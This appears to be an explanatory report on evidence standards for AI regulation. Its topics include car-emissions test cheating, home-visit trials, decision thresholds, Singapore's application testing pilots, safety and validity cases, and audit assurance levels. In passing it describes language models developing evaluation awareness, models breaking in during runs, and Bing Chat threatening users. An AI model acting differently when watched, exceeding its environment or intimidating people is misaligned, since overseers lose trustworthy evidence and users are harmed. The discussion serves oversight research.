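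Volkswagen went further and cheated on tests for nitrogen oxides, air pollutants that damage health. Software in its diesel cars detected the laboratory test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the emission controls fully only during the test. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit. In a study for the ICCT, researchers at West Virginia University had found high emissions by driving cars fitted with portable measuring equipment. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

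The EU had already been preparing road tests for air pollutants and introduced binding limits in 2017. It set each road limit by multiplying the laboratory limit by a conformity factor. For nitrogen oxides, the factor for new models was initially 2.1 and later 1.43. A diesel car with a laboratory limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre could therefore emit 168 on the road under the first factor and about 114 under the second. The factor allows for errors in portable measuring equipment, and the higher starting value also gave manufacturers time to adapt. One advantage of this approach is that the permitted gap is public.

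These limits don't apply to CO2, for which the EU brought in a more realistic laboratory cycle from 2017 and required fuel meters in new cars from 2021. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?*, used meter records from about 8 million cars to check the new cycle. Excluding plug-in hybrids, the gap between official and real-world CO2 values was 18% for cars registered in 2021 and 19% for those registered in 2023. Fuel records from a German website, which cover both the old and new cycles, put the gap at 37% for cars registered in 2016 and 11% to 12% for those registered from 2021 to 2023. The new cycle was clearly an improvement, but the gap has started to grow again.

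The gap between official and actual emissions was far larger for plug-in hybrids. A plug-in hybrid can run on its battery or on fuel, so its official figure depends on an assumption about how often people drive it on electricity. Drivers used electricity much less than the test assumed, and average emissions for cars registered in 2023 were about five times the official value. The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating* reports that the campaign group Transport and Environment puts the ratio at six for 2024. The EU plans to correct the assumption in 2027, but carmakers want it to cancel the change.

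AI evaluators make similar assumptions whenever they decide how a typical user will behave. An evaluator who assumes that patients will give a chatbot all their symptoms may be as wrong as the regulators who assumed that drivers would charge their cars. In either case, only records of use can reveal the mistake, because a better scoring rule would not show what people do.

Car regulators have an advantage over AI evaluators because a meter can measure fuel automatically in agreed units. AI companies have logs of conversations, but someone must judge whether an answer was harmful, and the harm may happen after the conversation ends. Test detection is also harder to deal with in AI. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that detected tests, so regulators could find it and hold the company responsible, but a language model may develop evaluation awareness without anyone intending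 it.

### Home visits: copying a programme or adapting it

Another difficulty with social programmes is that people can copy one closely and still get a different result. The Nurse-Family Partnership sends nurses to visit disadvantaged first-time mothers from pregnancy until the child's second birthday. Researchers tested it in three randomised trials in the United States, which enrolled about 400 women in Elmira, about 1,100 in Memphis and 735 in Denver. The Denver trial, described in *Follow-up study on the long-term effectiveness of the home-visiting program “ProKind”*, had 235 women visited by nurses, 245 visited by other trained staff and 255 in a comparison group.

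The benefits varied between trials. Women smoked less during pregnancy in Elmira and Denver, and boys had higher birth weights in Memphis. Some of the evidence was weaker than the programme's reputation suggests. *British Columbia Healthy Connections Project process evaluation* describes the programme as having the best evidence for preventing child maltreatment. One early result behind that claim came from a subgroup of 54 families in Elmira. By the age of two, 4% of visited children and 19% of the others had suffered verified abuse or neglect. According to *Assessing the medium-term impact of a home-visiting programme on child maltreatment*, the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −1 to 31 percentage points, which just includes zero.

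The English government adopted the programme in 2006 as the Family Nurse Partnership and later tested it in the Building Blocks trial. The trial recruited 1,645 pregnant teenagers at 18 sites between 2009 and 2010, and randomly assigned them to the visits plus usual care or to usual care alone. Its four main outcomes were smoking in late pregnancy, birth weight, another pregnancy within two years, and emergency visits or hospital admissions for the child in that time.

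The programme made no significant difference to any of these outcomes. In both groups, 56% of women smoked in late pregnancy and 66% became pregnant again within two years. Average birth weights differed by about 20 grams. Of the children whose mothers had nurse visits, 81% went to an emergency department or were admitted to hospital, compared with 77% of the other children.

Women in the English trial received more nurse visits on average than women in Denver. *Motivational interviewing competencies among UK family nurse partnership nurses* reports 27,853 visits in the English trial, or about 34 for each woman assigned to receive them. Nurses in Denver made about 28 on average. The number of visits is one measure of fidelity, which is how closely a programme follows its original design. Fidelity also covers what happens during a visit, so the visit counts alone don't rule out poor delivery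 as an explanation.

The comparison groups may explain more, because the English nurses may have had less to add to usual care than the American nurses did. *What is usual care for teenagers expecting their first child in England?* (Robling, Cannings-John and colleagues, 2018) found 161 different services across the trial's sites, from teenage pregnancy midwives to supported housing. Women in the usual-care group saw a community midwife about 11 times during pregnancy and had about 11 contacts with health visitors (public health nurses who support families) in the next 18 months. In the American trials, the comparison groups received office-based antenatal care, developmental checks for their children, referrals and free transport to appointments.

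Robling and colleagues also checked whether local staff had given extra help to women who didn't get the nurse visits, which would have hidden a real effect. They found little evidence of this. Their explanation is still plausible but unproven, because every woman in the trial had access to free public health care, so researchers couldn't see what the visits would have achieved in England without it.

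The participants differed too. Women in the Denver trial had several disadvantages, such as low income and little education, while the English trial selected women mainly by age and first pregnancy. The programme may help the most disadvantaged mothers more, in which case a trial with a broader group would find a smaller average effect.

A programme's results may depend as much on when it is tested as on where. In 2016, South Carolina began a trial that offered visits to about 4,000 women, with 2,000 in a comparison group. *Leveraging integrated data for program evaluation* describes it as the largest test of the programme so far. Researchers reported in 2022 that the visits had not significantly reduced poor birth outcomes, such as premature birth. Both the health services available to poor mothers and the mothers themselves had changed since the Elmira trial began in the 1970s.

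These results show why neither fidelity nor adaptation is always right. Copying the original programme keeps it close to the version researchers tested, but may repeat help that people already receive. Adapting it could fill gaps in local services, but the more the programme changes, the less the original trials apply to it. A sensible compromise is to keep the parts that seem to produce the benefit and adapt the rest, though researchers often don't know which parts those are.

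A deployer faces the same choice when it copies another organisation's AI system and safeguards. It should compare the results with what its users would otherwise have, as the English trial did, but most AI safety tests have no such comparison. It also can't wait as long for results. The English researchers began recruiting in 2009 and published their main results in 2015, and an AI developer would have replaced the model several times in that period.

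### The conditions that AI lacks

These arrangements work best when the product stays the same, people agree on what to measure, and somebody checks the laboratories. AI only partly meets each condition.

A single test is easiest to arrange when the product is stable. A drug company, for example, can't change its tablets without telling the regulator. An AI developer can fix a model version and keep it available, so that an institute in another country tests exactly the same model. Keeping the whole system stable in use is much harder, because the deployer may change its prompts or tools, and the documents the system looks up may change without anyone touching the software.

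Inspections would take money and legal authority, but not a scientific breakthrough. Inspectors could check logs, model versions and whether a test environment was really cut off from the internet, which Irregular's was not. Governments currently have no system of national inspections, comparable to the one for chemical laboratories, that lets them rely on each other's AI tests.

Agreeing on what to measure is the hardest condition to meet. Doctors in London and Memphis can weigh babies and get comparable numbers. AI evaluators still disagree about whether a refusal counts as a success, and researchers have no established measure of deception or loss of control. An inspector could confirm that a laboratory had followed its protocol without knowing whether the result meant anything. Institutes could start by sharing data where the measure is clearest, such as whether a model completes a defined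 hacking task, and wait to share data on less settled properties.

The history of car testing suggests that even all three conditions may not be enough. Europe's cars were stable products, everyone agreed on how to measure CO2, and official procedures governed the tests. Yet the gap between CO2 figures from the laboratory and those from the road grew for more than a decade. The ICCT first reported this gap in 2012, using fuel records that drivers had entered on a German website.

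## How much evidence should regulators ask for before they act?

The drivers on that website chose whether to record their fuel use, so they may not have been typical. European regulators had to judge how far to trust the records and whether records of that quality justified changing the official test.

People who argue about "evidence-based AI policy" often confuse how strong the evidence is with how much evidence regulators need before they act. Some point out that the evidence for the most serious risks is weak and conclude that regulators should wait. Others reply that the risks are too serious to wait, and treat this as though it strengthened the evidence. The quality of a study depends on its methods, whatever is at stake, while how much evidence is enough depends on what the regulator wants to do and the consequences of being wrong.

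### Two possible errors

| | The risk is real | The risk is not real |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator acts | The rule prevents harm | False alarm: people bear the cost of a needless rule (*F*) |
| The regulator waits | Missed risk: people suffer harm that the rule would have prevented (*M*) | Nothing is lost |

Let *p* be the chance that the risk is real, and let *M* be the harm the rule would prevent, minus the cost of the rule. Acting is better on average if *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means that

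*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

With invented figures, a regulator worried about one AI model might compare three rules.

| Possible rule | Cost of a false alarm (*F*) | Cost of a missed risk (*M*) | Act if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban the model | $2,850 million | $950 million | 75% |
| Require extra safeguards | $50 million | $950 million | 5% |
| Require incident reports | $1 million | $99 million | 1% |

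A regulator who puts the chance at 10% should require safeguards and incident reports but not ban the model. Better evidence might raise or lower the 10%, but it would not change the thresholds. (Medical panels that use GRADE make a similar separation when they rate evidence before they make a recommendation.)

The formula assumes a single, final decision. If a good trial will finish in six months and the harm is unlikely to happen before then, waiting may be better than any of the three rules. Acting early is also less risky if the regulation is easy to repeal. Much of the dispute is about these two conditions.

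### The case for a demanding standard

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on the risks of advanced AI models, and said that regulation must be based on empirical evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes him and several others who want a high standard of evidence for regulation, then argues against setting that standard too high.

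Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, would keep the existing rules until people understand AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. If a search engine already gives novices the same help, restricting chatbots takes something useful from millions of people without making weapons harder to build. Hong and colleagues made this comparison in their laboratory trial. A regulator who had relied on the forecasts of the trial's results would have greatly overestimated how much the models helped novices.

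In *AI Snake Oil*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to putting any probability on risks from artificial general intelligence, because there are no past data to calibrate it. If they are right, *p* is a guess, and using it in a formula can make it look like a measurement.

Rules may also be hard to undo. Companies reorganise their work to comply, and those large enough to afford it may come to like a rule that keeps smaller competitors out. Seventeen academics led by Rishi Bommasani argued in 2024 that policymakers should pursue "highly committal policy" only if the evidence for the risks meets a high standard.

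That is the most careful version of the argument because it applies only to rules that commit society to a course. Casado's version is broader and, if applied to every new rule, would also block rules that make companies disclose the information researchers need to measure marginal risk. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is a good reason to distrust exact probabilities, but a regulator who waits also relies on a guess that the risk is too unlikely or too small to justify acting now.

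### Why the existing evidence may mislead

Casper and colleagues accept that policy needs evidence. They argue that the available evidence is biased, so a regulator who acts only on what researchers have already shown will systematically neglect some risks.

Companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the technical and management choices behind it, so other developers could not learn from them.

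Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Developers can train a model not to insult a group of people and easily check whether it worked. But the model may still associate the group with worse words and ideas, which is harder to detect. A regulator who looked only at the easier test would conclude that the bias had gone.

A good record can be misleading too. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart during its 1986 launch. Nine successes are weak evidence of safety, because a shuttle with a 28% chance of failing on each launch would still succeed nine times in a row about 5% of the time. When a harm is rare and severe, a regulator should expect a short record to show no accidents whether or not the risk is real.

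Finally, many of the people who produce or interpret the evidence have a stake in the outcome. Casper and colleagues found that the 2024 article did not disclose the for-profit industry affiliations of five of its seventeen authors. A later note said that several authors had unlisted affiliations but did not name them. A conflict of interest doesn't make an argument wrong, but readers needed to know about the affiliations to judge the article.

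### Tobacco and fossil fuels

Casper and colleagues also argue that calls for more evidence warrant suspicion because tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used them to delay rules. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should take no action without "reasonably positive evidence" about smoking.

Strong evidence that smoking was harmful existed before the first US federal rule on it in 1966. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1954 American Cancer Society study that found a 52% higher death rate among smokers, and the US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964. The tobacco companies' own research had confirmed the harm, but they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty and supported organisations that would call for further studies. One executive wrote that "doubt is our product". The 1966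 rule required a single line on each packet saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health", which companies had lobbied for in place of a stronger warning.

Oil companies also knew more than they admitted. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps. In 1980 the institute published a booklet that played down the danger, six months after an engineer warned its task force that climate change could halt economic growth.

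The British government's Stern Review later put the cost of cutting emissions at about 1% of world output a year and the cost of doing nothing at 5% to 20%. If cutting emissions prevented all of that loss, it would be worthwhile when the chance of the loss was above 20% on the lower estimate, or 5% on the higher one. These thresholds are only a rough illustration, because the review's estimates already allow for some uncertainty.

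In both cases the companies attacked the quality of evidence that was already good. This let them avoid the harder argument over how much evidence was needed to justify a warning label or a cut in emissions. A regulator who separates the question of how good the evidence is from the question of how much is needed is more likely to notice this tactic.

These precedents are a limited guide to AI. Casper and colleagues compare a 2024 letter against SB 1047 with statements about tobacco and climate. The wording is strikingly similar, but an honest sceptic might write the same sentences. Bommasani and colleagues say they are not attributing the motives of tobacco and oil companies to AI companies. The danger was also real in all these precedents, as it was in the report's success stories about pesticides, building codes and seat belts. To learn how often a call for more evidence is justified,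 researchers would have to include alarms that turned out to be false.

### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues propose distinguishing substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Weak evidence may be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to introduce a labelling rule sooner, because labelling supplies the missing information.

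They list 15 goals for process rules that would apply whichever risk turns out to matter. For example, governments could require developers to:

- register their most advanced systems, including those they only use internally;
- have an independent third party assess the risks and report its access, methods and findings;
- monitor how people use a system after release and what effects it has;
- report serious incidents promptly.

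Governments could also protect whistleblowers and allow courts to compare a developer's safety records with those of its competitors. Casper and colleagues judged that, as of February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 goals and the UK only one. None of the seven jurisdictions they examined fully required independent assessments, and none let courts compare safety records.

Companies have a reason not to keep written records of dangers voluntarily. Their lawyers commonly advise against it, because an opposing lawyer may later use the records in court. An engineer who emails a supervisor about a fault may create a legal problem for the company. If every developer must keep records that outsiders can examine, a company gains less by staying silent.

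One objection Casper and colleagues consider is that the goals would burden developers. They reply that process rules usually cost much less than substantive ones and that the largest labs have already promised to do some of this work. This reply is convincing for registration, where a mistake mainly means unnecessary paperwork, but less so for independent assessments. Few people can test advanced models well, and assessing a harmless system takes time they could have spent on a dangerous one.

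The other objection is that process rules will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers, and that this is what evidence-based policy means. But policymakers can also misread information. For example, if a law made OpenAI publish GPT-6 Astra's biology score but not the rule for counting refusals, policymakers could easily make a bad decision.

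### Where the two sides agree

Newsom requested the California report in the month he vetoed SB 1047. Bommasani, who had led the 2024 call for a high standard of evidence, was one of its two lead writers. The report does not support or oppose any particular law. It recommends that policymakers focus on marginal risk, as Casado does, but also recommends policies that generate evidence, as Casper and colleagues do.

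The report defines evidence broadly enough to include historical comparisons, simulations and attempts to make a system fail, because the science of AI evaluation is still immature. Well-tested physics lets us predict that a nuclear weapon would cause enormous harm without seeing one explode. No comparable theory predicts what an AI agent will do in a new setting, so a simulation of an AI risk should carry less weight, but still some.

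Bommasani and colleagues want developers to publish more about their safety practices and testing, and want independent bodies to check the claims. They also recommend legal protection for outside researchers and a system for reporting harm after release. They cite an index that scored 14 major developers on transparency in 2024. The average score was 31% for transparency about how companies reduce risks and 15% for transparency about their models' effects on society.

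Bommasani and other academics, including all three leaders of the California report, make a related case in a 2025 article in *Science*. According to Stanford HAI's summary, *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, policymakers need ways to bring credible evidence together and should help scientists reach a consensus, including on what remains uncertain.

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* says that most existing institutions produce or summarise evidence without trying to settle what experts agree on. Its model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose authors discuss disagreements repeatedly instead of voting. If they still can't agree, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical likelihoods and publish dissenting comments.

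A panel like this could give AI regulators a more defensible *p* than any single lab or critic could. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection would still apply, since experts can agree on a guess, but the panel would show how widely experts' guesses differ. The paper acknowledges that NeurIPS depends heavily on the AI industry for funding, so the conference would need strict rules on conflicts of interest before it could host such a panel.

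### Who supplies the evidence

Regulators get some of their evidence from public comments. When a US agency asks for advice or proposes a rule, anyone can comment, and the agency must consider comments on a proposed rule before issuing the final version. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined what people cited in these comments. The researchers gathered 13,698 comments on 40 AI-related requests and proposals from 10 agencies, and kept 2,664 after removing very short comments, duplicates and unreadable files. They used a language model to extract the citations and checked its accuracy against a hand-labelled sample.

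Earlier researchers had warned that companies could gain control over rules by flooding regulators with technical material, but Tran and colleagues found little sign of this in the comments. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while a university comment of the same length cited nearly ten. Comments from governments, civil society organisations and trade associations also cited more sources than business comments. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites.

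Many commenters cited their own organisation's work. Of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis, 38 accounted for 55% of these self-citations. They were 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, nine universities and six trade associations, so a regulator cannot identify one-sided evidence just by checking whether it came from a company. About 42% of all citations to research were to papers that had not yet been peer reviewed. A regulator who excluded these papers would miss much of the newest work on AI.

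Tran and colleagues suggest that companies' calls for evidence-based policy may be a delaying tactic, since the companies' own comments contain so little evidence, but their data can't establish this. They counted citations without examining how commenters used them. A company may describe its own test results without citing anything, and a cited website may contain a detailed technical report. The study also covers only written comments and doesn't measure their effect on regulators, whom companies can also reach through lobbying and testimony.

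Companies have a further advantage because they design many of the tests that others cite. *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) compares this with how technical standards normally gain authority. The International Organization for Standardization has voting procedures, rules for balanced representation and ways of handling opposing views. In other fields, people agree on a standard before they evaluate whether products meet it, but AI companies often publish an evaluation first, and policymakers may treat it as a standard anyway. A company that writes a test for child safety or election misinformation can then appear to be an expert on that subject.

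Abdu and Jacobs also think comparing AI with older industries can help companies delay regulation. They cite testimony to the US Senate in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said testing was much less developed for AI than for cars and aeroplanes, and asked for funding for measurement. However, the passage they quote doesn't ask Congress to postpone a rule, and Amodei was right that testing was immature. Casper and colleagues start from the same fact and conclude that governments should require disclosure now. Whether a call for better measurement delays regulation depends largely on whether it comes with an obligation to measure.

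### Which evidence a rule should admit

If regulators accepted only the results of standard tests, they would exclude much of the evidence that shows when a test is wrong, although the rule might help keep out self-serving evidence and would make companies easier to compare. Anthropic found its models' break-ins by reading records of old runs, not by looking at a score. A nurse who knows that nobody at the clinic has time to check a chatbot's answers has important safety evidence that no benchmark will contain.

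If a regulator accepts any evidence it is offered, companies can submit only their best results, and the regulator can learn much less from a pass even when every result is genuine. Suppose half of all models are unsafe, safe models pass every test, and an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing any one test. If the regulator chooses the test, about 17% of the models that pass will be unsafe. If each company can run five independent tests and submit its best result, an unsafe model has a 67% chance of passing at least one, and about 40% of the models that pass will be unsafe.

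A company that claims its model is safe has an incentive to choose favourable results. The regulator can avoid most of this problem by naming the required tests in advance and making companies report every result, including failures. A company's safety claim should have to include these tests, but the regulator can still accept other evidence from anyone. For example, a clinic should be able to report a dangerous answer without running a benchmark first.

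Incident reports can show that a chatbot fails, but not how often. Ten reports of dangerous answers would mean a failure rate of 1% if the service had handled 1,000 conversations, but 0.001% if it had handled a million. A careful clinic may also report more failures than a careless one with a worse system. A few credible reports could still justify an investigation or a demand for the company's records, because these steps do little harm if the alarm is false. A ban would usually need much stronger evidence, unless the possible harm was extreme.

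Regulators should also say in advance what evidence would lead them to act and what would lead them to repeal a rule. Otherwise a company can respond to each new study by asking for another, as tobacco companies did, and a regulator can keep an expensive rule long after the evidence for it has weakened.

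## How can shared tests and local evidence be combined for AI?

A regulator that names its required tests in advance still has to decide who runs them. A developer can test its model once for all its customers, but only the deployer knows its own users, documents and staff. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, recommends balancing standardisation with customisation and using different tests for developers and deployers. It adds that similar evaluations across regions would cut companies' costs and help new ones enter the market. The article doesn't explain where shared tests should stop and local ones begin, but more detailed proposals do, and Singapore has tried one of them on real products.

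### Developers test the model, deployers test the system

In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation and its parent, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), began pairing 17 organisations that had deployed AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes the results. Every application was live or about to go live, and an outside firm had to test the whole application, not just the model inside it.

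The testers rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except for general risks such as toxic content. AIDX, for example, ran generic content-safety benchmarks on HealthHub, a health assistant from Synapxe. Testers could not use a public benchmark to check answers that came from a deployer's internal documents. Most had to write or generate test cases for the application, and 13 of the 17 pairs struggled to find or produce suitable test data.

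Changi General Hospital had an application that extracts key facts from medical reports and recommends follow-up care according to a clinical guideline. Its tester, Softserve, first compared the final output with a medical expert's answer, then added two checks inside the application. One compared the extracted facts with the expert's list. The other ran those facts through the guideline's decision tree to see which recommendation should follow. When the final answer is wrong, these checks help testers tell whether the model misread the report or misapplied the guideline. The hospital's clinicians also had to decide which facts mattered most. A standard score for summaries may weight all facts equally, but a colonoscopy summary with the wrong number of polyps could be useless.

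Many of the tests took the deployer and tester a combined 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, and a few took hundreds of hours. Teams tended to underestimate the time they would need from experts in the deployer's field. The pilot shows that outside firms can test whole applications with this much work, but because the organisers did not ask to see the results, it does not show how many faults the firms found or whether the applications became safer.

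IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) turns the pilot's lessons into voluntary guidance. A deployer:

1. identifies which of five risks matter for its application (inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leakage and vulnerability to adversarial prompts) and sets a threshold for each;
2. tests the application's outputs, then its components if it needs to find the cause of a failure;
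3. compares the results with the thresholds and decides what to fix.

IMDA lists public benchmarks, which deployers can reuse if the tests are well designed and represent the deployer's setting. It lists none for biased decisions or data leakage, because organisations differ in what they consider fair and which records they hold. For undesirable content, it recommends AILuminate for Western contexts and is developing separate benchmarks for Singapore and Southeast Asia. So even the most reusable tests may need regional versions.

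Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) gives more advice on the deployer's part of the work. It recommends that testers use the system the way its users do, with the same tools, memory and filters, but keep the test isolated from live services. No pass mark applies to every system, so the institute suggests that deployers can set their own by listing failures they will not accept however well the system does overall, and by comparing the system with an earlier version, similar systems or a person doing the same work.

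Layered testing can miss a risk if the developer and the deployer each assume that the other has covered it. A change in one layer can also invalidate results from the other. For instance, IMDA warns that fine-tuning a model (training it further for a particular use) can erode its safeguards, so the developer's safety results may no longer apply. Results from different deployers are also hard to compare, which Singapore AISI lists as an unsolved problem.

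### Arguments that connect the results

Somebody therefore has to explain how the results from both layers combine. In industries such as nuclear power and railways, operators do this with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. They divide the main claim into smaller ones and support each with evidence or a stated assumption. A health advice line might claim that its chatbot is safe enough for its callers because the model gives accurate advice, the local medical pages it consults are up to date, and callers with an emergency reach a person. The developer's tests could support the first claim but not the other two.

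Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, propose a related document called a validity case. An institution would write one for each claim that it relies on when it makes an important decision about people. The institution has to state:

- what it claims, about whom and for what decision;
- why its measurements support that meaning;
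- what else could explain the results;
- why evidence from elsewhere applies to its own setting;
- how far it may rely on the claim;
- who must answer a challenge;
- which changes or failures would require a new review.

The developer supplies evidence of what the system can do and where it is known to fail. The deployer justifies using the system locally, and an assessor judges whether the evidence is good enough. Mukundan and colleagues accept that shared evidence can reduce duplication, but they do not accept that it can replace the local justification.

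They illustrate the idea with an employer whose model predicts which staff will stay for a year. Managers read a low score as a sign of poor diligence, and the employer wants to reject those applicants automatically. The model predicted well among people the employer had already hired, but this doesn't show that it works for all applicants, that it measures diligence, or that automatic rejection would improve recruitment. An assessor would make the employer withdraw the claim about diligence and postpone automatic rejection until evidence supported it.

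A medical test cited by Mukundan and colleagues is closer to the advice line. Four public chatbots answered patient questions, 222 in all, and physicians judged between 5% and 13% of the answers unsafe, depending on the chatbot. The test was meant to find faults, so it supports the claim that these chatbots can give dangerous advice, but it doesn't estimate how often ordinary callers would receive it.

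The assessor can reach four findings, and each requires a different response. The examples in the last column apply them to the advice line.

| Finding | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The claim has no defensible meaning | Reword or withdraw it | "The chatbot is medically safe", with no definition of harm |
| The meaning is clear but the evidence is too weak | Gather evidence, narrow the use or don't rely on the claim | Nobody has tested Swahili answers that draw on local pages |
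| The evidence supports a limited use | Allow only that use, and monitor it | English questions, with a nurse on call |
| The evidence contradicts the claim, or an important assumption fails | Suspend the affected use, investigate and reconsider past decisions | The local pages turn out to be years out of date |

The main demands are the time it takes to write the case and the time of reviewers who know both the field and the statistics. Mukundan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether validity cases lead to better decisions, and that a completed template provides no assurance by itself. A team that wants to launch a product can usually write a fluent argument for launching it, so the method depends heavily on the reviewer.

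### Who checks the evaluators?

Deployers also have to decide how far to trust developers' evidence, which they can rarely check themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4) to indicate how much confidence an audit of a leading AI company deserves.

| Level | What the auditors can establish | Status |
|---|---|---|
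| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, with heavy reliance on what the company tells them | The best of current practice, and the proposed starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More about risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
| AAL-3 and AAL-4 | Conclusions that take progressively less on trust; at AAL-4, auditors can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

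Auditors would need access to the model's internals, its training processes, the company's staff and records of how the company makes decisions. Brundage and colleagues, who include people from the model-testing organisations METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, describe current practice as far from this. Most outside assessments use public information and public products. Developers that grant more access usually do so under private contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

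This account comes from people who know the work well, but some of their employers would probably gain business and influence if governments adopted the proposal. (The paper notes that authorship doesn't imply endorsement by employers.) The paper's description of the contracts does match METR's account of its work on GPT-5.6 Sol.

To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose financial ties, work under standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry in either direction. They also want alternatives to having companies pay for their own audits. An accreditation programme would certify auditors by level and speciality. An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees the accountants of listed companies, would oversee the programme and could revoke accreditation.

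Participants in Singapore's pilot asked for accreditation too, but the requirements there are much lighter so far. A sandbox programme followed the pilot, and according to AI Verify Foundation's *AIVF Sandbox Overview*, firms that want to test applications in it should already offer AI testing, demonstrate technical expertise and be able to distinguish testing a model from testing an application. These criteria may keep out firms with no experience, but they don't address conflicts of interest.

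High-assurance audits will be expensive because few people have the necessary skills and auditors would need to return repeatedly. Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to include the conditions under which it is valid and to expire automatically when those conditions no longer hold. A deployer that reused a finding would then know when to stop relying on it. However, even an AAL-4 audit of a developer would not reveal that a particular advice line's medical pages were out of date.

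### Sending local evidence back to the shared test

Deployers see failures that no developer or auditor could have anticipated. A feedback system would use these to improve the shared tests in four steps:

1. The deployer keeps its pre-launch test cases and reruns them whenever the model, tools or documents change.
2. It records complaints, harmful answers and cases in which staff overruled the system, together with the total number of conversations.
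3. It removes personal details and sends the failures to the developer and the body that maintains the shared test.
4. That body checks whether the same failures occur elsewhere, adds new items and has developers run the test again.

Current guidance helps more with the first two steps. Singapore AISI recommends that deployers reuse their tests after launch and decide in advance what would trigger a reassessment. Mukundan and colleagues want institutions to monitor when staff override a system and whether failures mainly affect particular groups. The last two steps need an organisation with the money and authority to collect reports from many deployers, as European regulators collect fuel data from cars.

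Reporting takes staff time, and removing personal details from medical conversations needs care. More seriously, the reports will not be representative. If careful deployers report most of the failures, the shared test will reflect their users' problems more than those of people using services that report nothing. The body would also have to keep some of the new items hidden so that developers can't train on them.

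### A health advice line chooses its tests

In the earlier invented example, the advice line expects half its conversations to be in Swahili. The developer tested the chatbot without the retrieval tool that searches local medical pages, some of which are outdated.

AISI summarises the French institute's advice for evaluators with limited resources. If the managers follow this advice, they will begin with the decision they face: whether to launch the chatbot, in which languages, and with the retrieval tool on or off. They can postpone any test that would not affect those choices and start with light versions of the rest. The institute also wants evaluators to report the limits of their work.

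| What the managers need to know | Evidence from elsewhere | What differs locally | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the model help someone make a weapon? | Tests by the developer and government institutes | Nothing relevant, unless the service fine-tunes the model | Reuse the results |
| Does it produce hateful content? | A shared content-safety benchmark | Half the conversations are in Swahili | Reuse for English; have native speakers check a sample in Swahili |
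| How often is its English advice harmful? | The developer's rates of 1% (single-turn) and 4% (multi-turn) | The retrieval tool | Reuse as a starting point, with a short test of the tool |
| How often is its Swahili advice harmful? | The developer's rate of 12%, from only 50 conversations | The retrieval tool and the outdated pages | Run the main bridging test here |
| Could it reveal callers' records? | None | The service's own data | Test locally |
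| Does it pass emergencies to a person? | General tests of medical knowledge | Local emergency numbers and staffing | Test locally, and fix any failure before launch |

The managers calculated earlier that they could accept a failure rate of up to 17.2% in Swahili. A light test might use 30 Swahili conversations with the tool switched on. If ten or more contained harmful advice, the managers could switch the tool off without further testing, because a system with a failure rate of 17.2% would fail that often in only about 2% of such tests. A less clear result would justify a larger test.

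Some problems take less work to investigate without test conversations. A nurse who reads Swahili could check the medical pages directly and remove the outdated ones. IMDA's component tests similarly examine parts of a system separately. If the chatbot does well without the tool and badly with it, the managers know to investigate the tool and the pages it uses. An afternoon spent checking those pages may improve safety more than another hundred test conversations.

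### Three hundred trials without a failure

The emergencies are harder to evaluate. Suppose a caller describes the signs of a stroke and the chatbot suggests rest instead of passing the call to a nurse. The managers want 95% confidence that the chatbot makes this kind of mistake in fewer than 1% of emergencies.

If the chatbot misses a share *p* of emergencies, the chance that it handles *n* independent trials without a miss is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To rule out a miss rate of 1% or more, this chance must be no higher than 5% when *p* is 1%:

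0.99^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The service therefore needs 299 trials with no misses. A shorter run with no misses would be much weaker evidence. ICH uses the same calculation for side effects.

| Trials, all successful | Highest miss rate still compatible with the result (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
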